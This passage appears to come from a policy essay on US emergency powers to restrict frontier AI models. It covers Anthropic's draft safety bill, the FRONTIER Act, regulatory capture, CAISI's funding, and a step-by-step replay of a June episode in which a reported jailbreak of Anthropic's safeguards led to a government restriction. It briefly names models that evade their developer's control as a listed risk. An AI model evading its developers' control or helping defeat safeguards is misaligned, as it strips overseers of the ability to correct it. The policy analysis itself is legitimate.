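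Anthropic's own draft bill was more cautious than either essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

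Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Any statute that replaces an undefined power with a defined one makes some interventions harder, and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would do so too. The better complaint is that the draft's threshold is too high. Anthropic asked for a power to block unsafe models but drafted one that officials could almost never use, so the predictability it offered would mainly benefit Anthropic.

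Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued for a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could update tests and severity ratings faster than Congress can. Creating this body would not settle who can order a suspension, because setting a standard and forcing a company to obey it within hours require different powers.

### Capture and political misuse

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would end up steering the regulation (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge has some force against review before release, because a large developer can afford evaluators and months of paperwork more easily than a start-up can, and may know the officials who write the tests. It applies much less to an emergency power, which costs a small company nothing until the company receives an order.

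Rasser replies that the June order, which one company's private report prompted, was itself a case of capture. To protect a new agency, he proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, a waiting period before they can join the industry, funding from Congress instead of fees, and an expiry date for the agency unless Congress renews it. These measures would help with most of the problems Sacks describes but not much with expertise, because nearly everyone who can judge a frontier model has worked for one of the companies or hopes to.

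In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Who pays the evaluators also affects their independence from the companies. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

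An agency that no company controls could still be misused to serve a president's interests. Requiring written reasons would make the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears harder but not impossible. Every model has weaknesses, so an official could act against a disfavoured company's model over a real weakness and ignore the same one in a friend's model. The duty to test comparable models would expose that pattern, and a court could ask about it. A power to hold back releases is probably easier to abuse than a power to suspend models, because a delay before launch is less visible than the suspension of a product already in use.

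### Silence, surprises and a small agency

Companies may stop telling the government about weaknesses if a report can lead to a shutdown, as Amazon's did for its own cloud customers in June. The Atlantic Council raises this objection to its own plan and suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A legal duty to report serious jailbreaks would go further, but officials cannot enforce it when only the company knows about the jailbreak, so the law also needs to reward reporting. A developer that reports a weakness in its own model within a day, with a temporary block already in place, could be guaranteed time to repair it before officials may order a suspension, unless attacks are under way. The FRONTIER Act makes a start by giving companies a chance to fix the problem, but it treats a company that reported the danger the same as one that hid it.

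A fixed list of harms will also miss some. The FRONTIER Act excludes the loss of value of shares from property damage, so if people used a model to crash a stock market, the lost share value would not count towards the $1 billion. A general clause for unlisted dangers would fill such gaps, but officials could also use it to bypass the list. Making the clause harder to use could limit this. Officials might have 30 days for a listed harm but only seven for an unlisted one, and for an unlisted harm they would also need the approval of two departments and a public statement of why the list did not fit. Congress could then add the new harm to the list if it agreed.

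The most practical objection is that CAISI lacks capacity. Rasser puts its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and its yearly spending at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank he cites, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. Khan warns that a review before release binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and this problem is more serious in an emergency. If BIS can act only on a CAISI finding, the government can't use its emergency power when the few staff who understand cyber exploits are unavailable.

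Rasser's proposed 72-hour review would take much less work than a full review, at least for models that CAISI has already tested. The law could also let BIS impose a block of up to 72 hours on its own, which would end automatically unless CAISI confirmed the danger. If CAISI took too long, the government could not extend the suspension, but it would still have been able to respond at the start.

### June 12 under the Atlantic Council's rules

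Had the Atlantic Council's proposal been law in June, with criteria already published, events might have gone as follows.

1. **Thursday, June 11.** Amazon's chief executive can still call the Treasury secretary, but the call has no legal effect. The report has to reach CAISI, which compares the bypass with the published threshold.
2. **Friday, midday.** Officials call Amodei and urge him to withdraw the model. He argues that the bypass is narrow. Both sides now have a text to argue about, and he can ask which criterion the bypass meets.
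3. **Friday afternoon.** CAISI has to decide whether to sign a written finding. The NSA's check of Amazon's results can inform it but can't replace it. If CAISI refuses, BIS has no authority to send the letter.
4. **Friday, 5:21 pm.** If CAISI signs, BIS sends the order together with the finding. Anthropic learns what the evidence is and how much notice it has. Customers learn that the order will expire on July 12 unless officials find new evidence.
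5. **Sunday, 5:21 pm.** Four congressional committees have the finding. In reality, four House members were still asking for the technical evaluations on June 18.
6. **The following weeks.** Anthropic appeals while its engineers build a new classifier. If that takes as long as it did, Fable 5 returns around July 1, with 11 days left on the order.

The outcome depends on the third step. Nobody has pointed to any harm from the bypass, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly of its safeguards. Under the literal standard of "broad, ongoing harm", CAISI could hardly have signed, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. Whether that would have been a good result depends on whether the technique worked on hard flaws as well as easy ones, which the public still does not know. Under a risk-based standard, CAISI would have had to investigate that question and could have signed.

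The Atlantic Council claims that its rules would have "dramatically changed" the episode, while allowing that the restriction might still have happened. The first claim is right about the procedure but less certain for customers, because the repair would have taken more than two weeks under any procedure. With an order in force, customers might still have lost the model for 18 days, though they would have had a date to plan around. The 30-day expiry would not have shortened the restriction, and it would have weakened the government's bargaining position, since Anthropic could have waited for the order to expire on July 12 instead of making commitments about future models.

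Mythos 5 might have gone offline even under the proposal, because the proposal's emergency limits apply to public access and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. If officials were worried about a foreign telecommunications company with access to Mythos 5, they could have used export controls against that access and left Fable 5 out of the letter, which would have spared nearly all of Anthropic's customers.

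The rules also would not have covered the Friday telephone calls. Officials would need a written finding to issue an order but not to ask a company to withdraw a model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. Making orders harder to issue will make requests more attractive to officials. Congress could require officials to record any request to withhold or withdraw a frontier model and send the record to the same four committees within 48 hours. A company could still agree by telephone, but someone outside the executive branch would know that officials had asked.
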